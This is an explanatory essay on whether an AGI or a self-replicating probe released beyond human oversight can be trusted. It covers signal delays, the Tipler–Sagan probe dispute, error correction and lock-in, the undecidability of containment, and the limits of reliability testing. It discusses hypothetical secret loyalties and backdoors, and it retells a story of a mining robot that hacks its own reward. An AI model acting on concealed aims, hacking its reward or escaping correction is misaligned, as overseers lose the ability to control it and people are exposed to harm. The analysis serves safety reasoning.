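# Trusting AGI and Its Builders When a System Cannot Be Recalled

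## What it means to release an AI that nobody can correct

Releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system beyond oversight means placing it where nobody can observe it in time to correct, stop or recall it. The stakes are highest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. After such a release, everyone else depends on the system and on its builders, meaning the companies, governments and staff who train it and decide where it will operate. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". He argued that anyone who starts such a machine needs to be certain of having given it the purpose they really want, because it will carry out a merely similar purpose before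 anyone notices the difference.

The important word in that passage is "data". A person controls a machine through feedback. She sees what it is doing, compares that with what she wants, acts, and looks again. An off switch only lets her act. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. The owner of a machine with a working switch may likewise not know when to use it until it is too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

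Wiener also denied that writing a program gives a person control over it. The draughts-playing programs of his day learned from records of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. He thought people might come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps long after it has finished its task. He saw a further difficulty when realistic trials are impossible. Nobody could train a machine for "push-button war" on real wars, so its builders would have to use war games. If the scoring of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country failed to survive. Similarly, a system bound for release is trained and tested only where people can still switch it off.

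### Three ways oversight ends

Oversight can end because a system acts too fast, is too far away, or has been copied so widely that nobody can collect all the copies. Speed and distance are both problems of timing. If a signal takes time *s* to travel each way between the system and its overseers, and the overseers need time *h* to notice a fault and decide what to do, they can correct it only when 2*s* + *h* is less than *T*, the time between the first sign of the fault and irreversible harm.

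A fast machine reduces *T*, as in Wiener's example of a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he senses. Distance increases *s*, and no engineering can reduce *s* below the time light takes to travel that distance.

| Destination | Signal, one way | Shortest wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.27 seconds | 2.54 seconds |
| Mars, near its farthest | about 22 minutes | about 44 minutes |
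| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star of the Alpha Centauri system | 4.25 years | 8.5 years |

The lunar figure is an average from the European Space Agency's page *Ten things you didn't know about the Moon* (2021), and the stellar one follows from the distance of 4.25 light-years in NASA's *Our Nearest Celestial Neighbor?*. For Mars, the delay changes as the planets move. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated a maximum of about 22 minutes in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*. A public NASA page gives a range of four to 24 minutes, though the distances it lists correspond to about three and 22. The Sun also disrupted communication for two to three weeks in every crewed mission that McBrayer and her colleagues modelled. A relay spacecraft off to one side of the Sun could carry signals around it, but this would add about five minutes each way.

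Mission controllers already work with signal delays. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, written the day before the Curiosity rover landed on Mars, explains that controllers track both when an event happens at the planet and when Earth hears of it. The two times were then more than 13 minutes apart. Even if a controller had reacted instantly to a fault in her data, her command would have reached the spacecraft at least 26 minutes after the fault occurred. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that a rule from Earth means little if it arrives after the emergency is over, so each distant station must have some authority of its own, and law shifts towards "deferred verification", or checking afterwards. People on Earth could still correct a fault on Mars that takes days to do harm, but at Proxima Centauri they would have time to respond only if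 the fault unfolded over many years.

Copying prevents oversight even when there is plenty of time to act. Someone may notice a fault early and know how to fix it, but have no way to reach every machine that runs the system. This is already true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Self-replicating probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material, would be hard to correct both because they are far away and because there are many copies.

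### Trust and the evidence for it

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something, and trustworthiness is whether that person or thing deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* likewise treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, and gives competence and willingness as the clear conditions of trustworthiness. In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Releasing an AI beyond oversight removes that ability altogether, so it is close to a pure case of trust in this sense.

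Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from predictability. An employee may be certain that her boss punishes whoever brings bad news, and therefore not risk bringing any. The researchers named three grounds for thinking someone trustworthy: ability, which is skill in the matter at hand; benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit; and integrity, which is keeping to principles that person accepts.

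Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an object of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can rely on an alarm clock, but if it breaks they are disappointed rather than betrayed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an article in which Mark Ryan concludes that nobody can properly trust an AI system, because it has no emotional states and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. *Keep Trusting* takes the middle position that trust in AI systems and trust between people share a core but are distinct notions. Whether "trust" is the right word matters little to a decision about release, since people are exposed to the machine's conduct either way. The dispute does show, however, that builders can betray the public in a way that a machine, on Ryan's view, cannot.

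People can be willing to depend on a system for any reason, including its charm, so the evidence needs a separate term. Assurance is evidence that a system will behave as claimed, and that people other than its builders can examine. Some researchers use the word more broadly. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, counts as an assurance any property or behaviour of an AI agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. His title is a line spoken by HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The line is an assurance by his definition if it affects the listener's trust, but not by the narrower definition, because it provides no evidence about the computer.

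Verification means checking a claim about a system without relying on the word of whoever makes the claim. If a builder publishes a test score, an outsider can verify it by rerunning the test on her own equipment, provided she can establish that she tested the same system the builder intends to release.

### The machine and its builders

Whether people can rely on a released system depends on whether it does what its builders intended and, separately, whether those intentions match what the builders told everyone else.

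| | Builders intended what they told everyone | Builders intended something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine does what its builders intended** | The system behaves as announced | The system carries out an aim that its builders concealed |
| **Machine does something else** | Honest builders have made a mistake | The system follows neither the announced aim nor, reliably, the concealed one |

Most of Wiener's stories are about honest builders with a faulty machine. In "The Monkey's Paw", a W. W. Jacobs tale that he retells, a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Nobody in the story lied about the wish. In the opposite case, the machine works exactly as its builders intended, but they have misdescribed it. It might have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its declared purpose. The builders' own tests would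 reveal no fault, because the machine meets their standards.

Mayer and colleagues held that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and gave the example of a would-be mentor who has high integrity but lacks the knowledge to help. For builders, ability bears mainly on whether the machine will work as intended, while benevolence and integrity bear mainly on whether the public has been told the truth about the intention. Evidence on one question is poor evidence on the other. A better method for making machines follow their builders' wishes moves cases from the bottom row of the table to the top, but not from the right column to the left. If the builders are dishonest, it may make matters worse, since a concealed aim is more dangerous in a machine that pursues it competently.

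Builders are also groups of people, and one employee may intend something that the company does not. The public description may be so vague that nearly any behaviour would fit it. The top-left cell does not guarantee a good outcome either, because builders can openly announce a bad aim and achieve it.

### How trust usually forms, and why release interrupts it

People seldom settle questions of trust in advance. They start with small dealings, correct what goes wrong and keep some penalty in reserve. In the political theorist Russell Hardin's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people start with a rough estimate of someone's trustworthiness and revise it as evidence comes in. He holds that the other party is trustworthy largely because they have an interest in keeping the relationship going. In the earlier theories that Mayer and colleagues collected, the sources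 of trust include past interactions and a credible threat of punishment.

By the time a system is released, its builder may have years of experience with it. But that whole record comes from a time when people could watch the system and stop it, and they need to know how it behaves when they cannot. Evidence from after the release may still arrive, by radio or in the news, but too late to inform the decision to release it. Fast systems that work in short runs are a partial exception, because people can study one run before they permit the next, as long as no single run does lasting harm.

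Early mistakes about trust are normally tolerable because people can correct them. A household that hires a poor accountant finds the errors and hires another. After the release of an AI that nobody can correct, a mistake about trusting it stands, because people either don't learn of it in time or can't act on it.

Punishment works only if someone can reach the offender and the offender has something to lose. An interstellar probe has no future dealings with Earth to protect, so the motive Hardin describes does not apply to it. The builders are easier to reach. A court can still fine the company behind a high-speed trading system or a downloadable model, and the prospect of a fine may make the company careful beforehand. But this works only if the harm is discovered while the company still exists and is within the court's jurisdiction. Nobody can count on that when the first news takes years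 to arrive. Mayer and colleagues would add that fear of punishment produces cooperation, which does not require trust. Much everyday reliance on companies may depend on this fear rather than on trust, in which case the public has less practice in trusting companies than it seems.

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, models a principal who must choose between trusting an agent and monitoring it, based on how strongly the agent's incentives and character tempt it to exploit that trust. A principal who releases an AI beyond oversight can no longer monitor it, so the only choice is whether to trust the system or not release it.

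### What the loss of oversight costs

Suppose a system has a serious flaw with probability *q*, the flaw causes a loss *L* if nobody catches it, and overseers catch it with probability *d* and repair it with negligible loss. The expected loss is then about *q*(1 − *d*)*L* with oversight and *qL* without it. To keep the expected loss the same after releasing a system that nobody can correct, the builders must cut the probability of the flaw from *q* to *q*(1 − *d*).

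If an AI has a 1 in 100 chance of having a flaw that would cause 1,000,000 units of harm, and overseers catch 99% of such flaws, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100. Without oversight, the expected loss is 10,000. To bring it back to 100, the builders would have to make the flaw 100 times less likely, reducing its probability to 1 in 10,000. That factor would be 10 if overseers caught 90% of flaws, and 1,000 if they caught 99.9%. The better the oversight was, the more the builders must reduce the chance of a flaw to compensate for losing it. A good safety record under supervision is therefore weak support for release, because there will be few disasters if flaws are rare, but also if flaws are common and the overseers are good at catching them.

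The factor depends on the assumptions. If each repair itself causes a loss of 1% of *L*, the factor at *d* = 0.99 drops from 100 to about 50. But *L* may grow after release, which would raise the factor, because an uncorrected flaw keeps doing damage and every copy of the system shares it. The value of *d* also depends on the kind of flaw and on who is watching. Overseers may catch few of the flaws that stay hidden under observation, so even a supervised system is not very safe from them. Where the builders are the only overseers, *d* is close to zero for an aim that they themselves concealed, because they control the switch and don't want to use it. Only oversight by somebody else gives much protection against that danger.

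The calculation leaves out benefits. Someone who expects enough good from a distant probe or a very fast system could reasonably accept a higher expected loss, though the loss may fall on people who don't share the benefit.

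## Arguments from self-replicating space probes

Nobody has built a self-replicating probe, so the arguments about releasing one rest on physics, biology and probability rather than experience. They began as a by-product of the question of whether intelligent life exists elsewhere. In the early 1980s, scientists disagreed about whether an advanced civilisation would send out such probes, which led them to ask whether it could trust the machines.

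### The dispute of 1980 to 1983

In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a paper published in English in 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler (1981) argued that humans are the only technological civilisation in the galaxy, because any other would have sent out self-replicating probes. He reasoned that a species able to send radio messages between the stars would also have rockets and computers. It could soon build a universal constructor, a machine that can make any device, including itself, from raw materials and a program. Tipler assumed that this machine would have human-level intelligence, so each probe would in effect carry an AGI. At each star, the probe would mine asteroids and comets, build copies of itself and launch them at the nearest stars. With 1970s rockets, each trip would take 10,000 to 100,000 years, but the copies would cover the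 galaxy within 300 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old and no probe has turned up in the solar system, so Tipler concluded that nobody else had ever been able to send one.

The senders would pay only for the first few probes. Tipler estimated that three would cost about $3 billion, and he noted that the probes would keep going even if the civilisation that launched them died out.

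Tipler saw that a civilisation might refuse to build the probes for fear of losing control, since an imperfect copy might lack the program that kept the machines obedient. He proposed integrating that program so closely with the rest that a copy without it would fail altogether, and compared this to the constraints that geneticists place on cells in recombinant DNA work. He also suggested that the probes could found colonies of their makers' species, which would destroy any probe that escaped control. But he thought the makers might not mind losing control. A probe with human-level intelligence would be a person made of metal, and a civilisation that had extended rights to more and more of its own members might recognise the probe's right to freedom too.

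A tightly woven control program protects against losing the controls, but not against controls that were wrong from the start. Tipler expected the probes to synthesise the colonists from genetic information and robots to raise them, so the colonies would depend on the machines they were supposed to police. His appeal to the machines' rights does not restore control. It might console the makers, but it would not console another species whose solar system the freed machines enter.

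Other scientists responded to a shorter version of the paper in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters from March 1982. The astronomer Frank Drake objected that Tipler treated what was possible as inevitable. Gregory Benford, of the University of California, Irvine, argued that the machines would mutate as living things do, because "no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction" and cosmic rays would alter them in flight. The machines might change their motivations, compete with their makers for raw materials, or return to destroy the home planet's biosphere. He expected a wise society to keep any such machines within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly a thousand light-years. An order could still take a thousand years to reach a probe at that range, so the probes' own programming would have to enforce the limit, and Benford expected that programming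 to mutate.

Carl Sagan and William Newman made the argument from prudence in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), which Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) describes. They thought self-replicating probes were too much like viruses for anyone sensible to build. The probes would spread unchecked, consume a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials, and endanger both their makers and every species they met. Civilisations able to build them would realise this and choose not to, which would explain why no probes have appeared here.

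Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did. In Tipler's scheme, a probe makes the copies it needs and then explores its new solar system. He put the payload at about 1,000 tons. Even if the rocket and fuel made each probe 100,000 times heavier than that, one probe for each of 100 billion stars would require only about a seventh of the Moon's mass in total. If the probes instead kept doubling, and neither travel nor materials limited them, the descendants of a single payload would outweigh all the stars in the galaxy in fewer than 120 doublings. The danger therefore depends mostly on whether the instruction to stop copying is reliable.

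Prudence can explain the missing probes only if it holds in every civilisation, since one reckless launch would be enough to fill the galaxy. Centauri Dreams cites the principle of non-exclusiveness, the writer David Brin's name for the idea that alien species will not all behave alike. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, sided with Tipler partly for this reason and called Sagan's sociological explanations weak. Tipler still maintained in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that expansion, once begun, never stops, and that he had answered every objection elsewhere.

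This weakness does not affect prudence as advice, because recklessness is still unwise even if some civilisation may be reckless. People also cannot infer from the empty solar system whether the probes would be safe, because there would be none here if nobody else exists, if everyone else is careful, or if the machines break down on the way. Robert Freitas, an early designer of self-replicating probes, added in 1983 that the evidence could rule out only a "rapacious, cancer-like" kind of technology; quieter probes might have escaped notice.

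### Building in restraint

In *The Case for Interstellar Probes*, Freitas (1983) considered spacecraft better than radio for exploration and contact. Ellery describes Freitas's 1980 design as carrying a 450-tonne robotic factory with repair machines and "verification testers". Freitas later worked on the safety of replicators more generally, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses how to design machines that cannot evolve out of their makers' control.

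Freitas and Merkle drew on Taylor's observation about John von Neumann, the mathematician whose theory of self-replication lies behind all these proposals. Von Neumann wanted to know how machines could evolve to become more complicated, so he designed a machine that could build anything and could survive some kinds of mutation. Designers who want to prevent evolution can instead make a replicator that builds only a fixed list of parts and fails when its program changes, which is a more thorough version of Tipler's woven-in control program. They also expected less abstract control instructions to make replicators safer. An order to extract iron from a particular kind of rock leaves less room for error than an order to obtain whatever the mission needs.

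An interstellar probe simple enough for its makers to analyse completely may be too simple to do its job. Drake pointed out that its factory would have to work on many possible surfaces, some of which its makers could not predict. Tipler replied that the probe would aim for asteroids and comets rather than planets, but he still gave it human-level intelligence and the ability to build any device. The farther the probe travels, the less its makers know about what it will meet, and the more they have to leave to its judgement.

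Ellery proposed limiting the number of generations of probes. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes the biological limit he based this on, the Hayflick limit, which is the number of times an ordinary human cell can divide before it stops. The limit on probes must be low to be useful. If every probe made two copies and then stopped replicating, 37 generations would produce more probes than the galaxy has stars, while 20 would produce about a million. Probes must also copy their generation counter accurately. A probe with a faulty counter that kept replicating would leave more descendants than the others, so natural selection would favour that fault.

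In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose progeny could build cities and launch spaceships, while their programs remained "always under human control". People could try to maintain that control over a factory on Earth by watching it, but control over a distant probe has to be built into its program.

### Whether instructions survive copying

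In von Neumann's scheme, the parent machine follows a stored description of itself to build its offspring, and separately copies that description without interpreting it, as Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains. Living cells do much the same with DNA. An offspring with a bent arm can therefore still pass on a perfect description of a straight one. Damage becomes hereditary when it alters the description or the machinery that copies it.

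Axel Kowald argued in *Why Is There No von Neumann Probe on Ceres?* (2015) that copying errors could explain the absence of self-replicating probes. Because no copying process is perfect, errors build up over the generations, and faulty machines make worse copies until the probes stop working. Biologists call this an error catastrophe.

If a program has *L* bits and each has a probability *u* of changing when a probe copies it, the whole copy is correct with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. If every error were fatal and each probe made ten copies, the population would shrink once the average copy contained more than about 2.3 errors, because fewer than one copy in ten would then be correct. A program of a trillion bits (125 gigabytes), copied with an error rate of one in a million per bit, would average a million errors per copy.

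Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman took a very different view of digital information in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argued that a civilisation with AGI could preserve a detailed statement of its values without loss and build institutions that would pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Their argument relies on error correction, in which a computer stores redundant copies of information, compares them and repairs any that differ, so that errors do not pass to the next generation.

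If the probe in the example stores every bit nine times and takes a majority vote when it copies, a bit changes only if at least five of its nine versions are wrong, which has a probability of about 126*u*⁵, or 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸. If probes made 100 billion copies of the program, one for each star, the chance that any contained an error would be about 1 in 80,000. Existing error-correcting codes can achieve this reliability with much less storage.

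The calculation assumes that the nine versions fail independently and that the voting circuit works. A burst of radiation might damage all nine at once. During a flight of 10,000 years or more, the probe would also have to keep checking and rewriting its memory, because errors accumulate even without copying. *Prospect of von Neumann probes* cites Matloff (2022) for the view that the stability of computer memory on such flights is unresolved. Codes that protect stored data also can't prevent a factory from making a bad voting circuit out of impure ore. Each new machine would need testing before launch, and the testers would have to work too.

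Kowald's argument is therefore strongest for the hardware and weakest for the program. A probe can keep nine copies of its program and correct errors by majority vote, which living things can't do with their genomes, so his comparison with biology fails there. For everyone else, an error catastrophe would be one of the better outcomes, because the probes would die out. Benford's mutants are more worrying, but they require errors that change what a machine does while leaving it working, and error correction makes those extremely rare too.

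No amount of error correction would remove a flaw in the original program, so the more accurately the probes copy themselves, the more the outcome depends on what the builders put in at the start. If the builders wrote a bad rule for recognising inhabited planets, every probe would inherit it, and the repair system would restore the rule whenever radiation damaged it. The probes would also inherit and preserve a secret loyalty or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present.

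The AI might also revise its instructions deliberately. Tipler wanted probes that would never become obsolete, so he suggested that each could build the newest devices when it arrived, and he mentioned sending it information by microwave. A probe that accepts new instructions from home can receive corrections, but also a rival's orders. A probe that redesigns itself can change without any orders. In a story by David Eubanks, which a reader posted under *Science Fiction and the Probe*, an asteroid-mining robot keeps improving its own hardware and software. Without any copying error, it eventually discovers how to write values directly into the part of itself that rewards successful mining, so it gets the reward without mining any ore.

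Storing the original values safely does not prevent this, because an AI has to interpret them. Two probes with identical instructions to protect intelligent life might disagree about whether a newly discovered organism is intelligent. One of them might also alter the program that compares its conduct with the stored text. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made separate claims about preserving values and pursuing them, and error correction supports only the first. An AI that wanted to keep its goals would have reason to use error correction itself, but it would protect bad goals just as carefully as good ones. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot change.

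### Many settlements and a single disaster

Even if every probe does what its makers intended, it may found a settlement that later makes its own decisions. Jordan Stone argued in the essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that spreading to many stars increases the danger to civilisation as a whole. Settling a second planet protects people from an asteroid that hits the first, but some disasters, if they are possible, would spread from wherever they began. Stone's examples include hostile self-replicating machines; strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact; and vacuum decay, in which a region with different physical laws would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Any settlement could start such a disaster, on purpose or by accident, and distance would prevent the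 others from supervising it.

If each of *N* settlements independently has a probability *p* of starting a disaster, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at one in a million and *N* at one million, this comes to 63%. To keep the total risk at 1%, each settlement's risk would have to be about one in a hundred million. Stone had in mind hundreds of millions of star systems, and for a hundred million the figure would be about one in ten billion. If the risk recurs every century, *N* is the number of settlements multiplied by the number of centuries, and Stone concluded that disaster becomes practically certain over time. He wanted people to work out how to govern such settlements before sending an interstellar mission.

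The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion about time holds only if the risk does not fall too quickly. If a civilisation has a 0.1% risk of disaster in its first century and halves that risk each following century, its total risk stays below 0.2% forever. Stone could answer that a million separate civilisations are unlikely to all keep reducing their risk that quickly.

One reader who replied to Stone thought that most of the disasters on his list either could be defended against or depend on doubtful physics. The reader argued that a civilisation that has surrounded even one star with energy collectors could go extinct only if present physics is deeply wrong. Stone answered that he could imagine dismissing each item separately but not the whole list. In a 2026 sequel he put the probability that such disasters are real, and able to destroy a galactic civilisation, at between 20% and 70%,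 depending on the day. Multiplying the 63% by those figures gives a range of 13% to 44%. This range is no more reliable than the estimate behind it, which is one person's guess about unknown physics.

Defence is most plausible against machines. A hostile probe travelling at Tipler's speed of 0.03% of the speed of light would take about 17,000 years to cross five light-years, while a radio warning would take five. Stone accepts in the sequel that self-replicating spacecraft may be fairly easy to resist, unless somebody releases them in empty regions where they can multiply first. There would be no defence against vacuum decay and no warning of it, because no signal can outrun it.

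Another reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* hoped that distance would save some settlements, because a disaster at one probe should never reach another if the two fly apart at nearly twice the speed of light. A reply pointed out that speeds do not add this way. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 0.7 times the speed of light move at about 0.94 times the speed of light relative to each other, so light from one can still reach the other. The expansion of the universe would eventually separate them, after about 20 billion years according to the reply, but that figure came from the chatbot o3 and needs a better source. Expansion never separates settlements within a galaxy, because gravity holds the galaxy together. At best, a disaster spreading at the speed of light would spare only those at the outer edge of settlement who were still travelling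 away from it at nearly that speed.

The formula also assumes that the settlements fail independently. If they all ran the same AI and faced the same conditions, they would tend to fail together or not at all, and Stone calls a lack of divergence one of the strongest objections to his argument in his sequel. If the shared program has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a flaw that makes every settlement start a disaster, and there is no other source of risk, the probability of disaster is one in a million, however many settlements there are. Putting a monitoring AI on every probe would be one way to make the settlements behave alike.

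Tipler's plan to launch three probes, however, does not protect against a fault that they all share. He needed only one to succeed, and assumed that their failures would be statistically independent. If so, and each fails with probability one in a thousand, all three fail with probability one in a billion. If a common design fault causes the failures, the probability that all three fail stays at one in a thousand. An unknown hazard could have the same effect. Drake (1985) discussed the suggestion that interstellar space contains undetected particles about a centimetre across, which would destroy a fast spacecraft, though studies of meteors did not support this.

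Making every settlement alike also makes the outcome for all of them depend on one judgement before launch. The one-in-a-million figure must apply to the shared program, and its builders may be unable to show that the risk is that low. If the evidence supports only 90% confidence that the program is free of such a flaw, the whole galaxy faces a 10% risk.

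## What proofs and tests can establish before release

Builders who want more than 90% confidence in a program can reason about it, run it, or both. Mathematicians have worked out how much confidence each method can give. Many of their results show what a method cannot establish, but each of these results rests on assumptions, and builders can sometimes design a system for which those assumptions do not hold.

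### Why no program can check every other program

A question is decidable if a single program can answer it correctly in finite time in every case. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that the halting problem, whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, is undecidable. Henry Gordon Rice later proved a much more general result, now called Rice's theorem. By this theorem, whether a program has a given property is undecidable if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and if some programs have it and others do not. "Never harms anyone" is such a property, if someone can define it precisely enough.

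Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain why no verifier can be right about every AI. Suppose a verifier could read any AI's code and correctly report whether the AI always behaves acceptably. Someone could then write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The AI would misbehave if the verdict were "acceptable" and behave perfectly if it were "unacceptable", so the verifier would be wrong in both cases.

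*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. A perfect containment system would have to predict whether running the AI's program in the present state of the world will harm people, and block it if so. The paper shows that no predictor can do this for all programs. Its proof adds a harmful action to the end of an arbitrary program, so that the combined program does harm only if the original program stops. A perfect predictor of harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

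Alfonseca and colleagues extended their result from "all programs" to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to simulate any other program on any input. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge disputed this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that builders need to know about one particular program, not arbitrary ones. People have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI that never simulates arbitrary programs, and the problems people want solved do not seem to require such simulation.

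The reply is right that Rice's theorem rules out an inspector that gives a correct yes or no for every program submitted, but not one that may answer "don't know". Builders considering a release can treat "don't know" as a refusal and keep redesigning the system until they have a proof, and a regulator could require a company to do the same. Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers prove things about restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they thought the restrictions would make an AI useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be true, but it is an engineering judgement that they did not prove.

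The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* states, so in principle a checker could go through them all. Melo and colleagues argue that the checker would have to be enormously larger than the machine it checks, and that checking the checker would require a still larger one. One megabit of memory allows about 2^1,000,000 states. In practice, the size of a system limits what people can prove about it more than undecidability does.

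A system that redesigns itself after release has to judge its own successors. It can accept only those it can prove safe, the same standard its builders should have applied to it, but it will then reject many good designs along with the bad ones. If its builders let it rely on anything weaker than proof, their original proof no longer covers its successors.

### Machines designed for checking

Aircraft engineers reached a similar conclusion about design long ago. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler held that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, is practical only if designers plan for it. Melo and colleagues make the same case for AI. They start with a finite set of parts and operations that have been proved acceptable, and build larger systems only by combining them in ways that preserve the proof. This method can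 produce infinitely many systems, although they are a small selection of all possible programs.

An ordinary feed-forward neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of simple calculations on each input. If the input has *L* bits, someone could in principle run the network on all 2^*L* inputs and examine every output, so whether it ever produces a given output is decidable. But for a black-and-white picture of only 1,000 pixels, there are about 10^301 possible inputs, far too many for anyone to check this way.

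Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and the system replaces any that fail with a harmless default. Every output of the filtered system then passes the judge's check, whatever the network inside does. But writing a judge that recognises every harmful command a distant probe might give its factory may be as hard as building a trustworthy probe, because the judge would have to predict each command's consequences. A judge that checks commands one at a time could also let through each step of a plan that is harmful as a whole.

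An AI agent runs a model in a loop, feeding the results of each step into the next. Even if every step finishes, the loop may never end, and then there may be no final output to judge. Melo and colleagues propose forcing every system to halt, for example with a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps. They also propose subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs anything the system could achieve by continuing. The penalty works only if the system really pursues the reward its builders wrote down, which is in doubt. A counter outside the model does not depend on what the system pursues.

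Melo and colleagues say that halting only makes it possible to check a system, and does not make the system well behaved or the check easy. This could be valuable for fast systems that work in short runs, which people can examine one at a time. An interstellar probe could carry a counter too, but the limit would have to allow for thousands of years of operation, and nobody could examine all the ways such a long run might go. Stopping and restarting the probe at intervals would not help, because the restarts would form a loop of their own.

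### How much testing can show

When proof is out of reach, builders can run the system and count failures. Suppose that it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then

e^(−λ*T*).

If a system fails at a constant rate of 3/*T* per hour, the probability that it gets through *T* hours of testing without a failure is e^(−3), or about 5%. At higher failure rates, the probability is lower. Testers who see no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For separate trials instead of hours, the bound is 3/*n* after *n* trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of operations with no complications. After 100 operations without a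 complication, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

The 95% confidence level means that testers who always follow the rule will state a bound that is too low at most about 5% of the time. They cannot conclude that this particular system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how plausible a fault was before the test.

The rule makes very low failure rates expensive to demonstrate.

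| Failure rate to rule out | Testing with no failures, one copy | 10,000 copies at once | 1,000,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per thousand hours | 125 days | 18 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 1 per million hours | 340 years | 12.5 days | 3 hours |
| 1 per billion hours | 340,000 years | 34 years | 125 days |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot feasibly show that software is reliable enough for aircraft and other machines on which lives depend. Their example was a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy of a system that only just met that standard would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise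 concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because the machines they had in mind were expensive. Copies of an AI program cost much less, and a builder with enough computers might run a million of them in simulated surroundings. This considerably weakens their argument about faults that can appear at any moment, but not about faults that take time to develop, because testers who run a million copies for four months each never see what one copy does in its tenth year. Butler and Finelli noted that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to measure it separately for each stage.

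For a release, counting whole missions is often simpler. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1%, builders need about 300 complete trial missions without a failure. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million. For a 10,000-year flight, even 300 trials add up to 3 million years. Builders could simulate the flights faster, but they would then be relying on the simulator to be accurate.

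Engineers have tried two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the improvement that comes with fixing bugs. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose chance of failing on each input was 98% after the first fix and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 fixes. But the later bugs appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. (The figure matches the one in the table only by coincidence.)

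The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote on the output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and they found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli added that a long test without a shared failure can be misleading. Versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours might run for a century without failing together, and a tester who then assumed independence could underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

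### When use differs from the test

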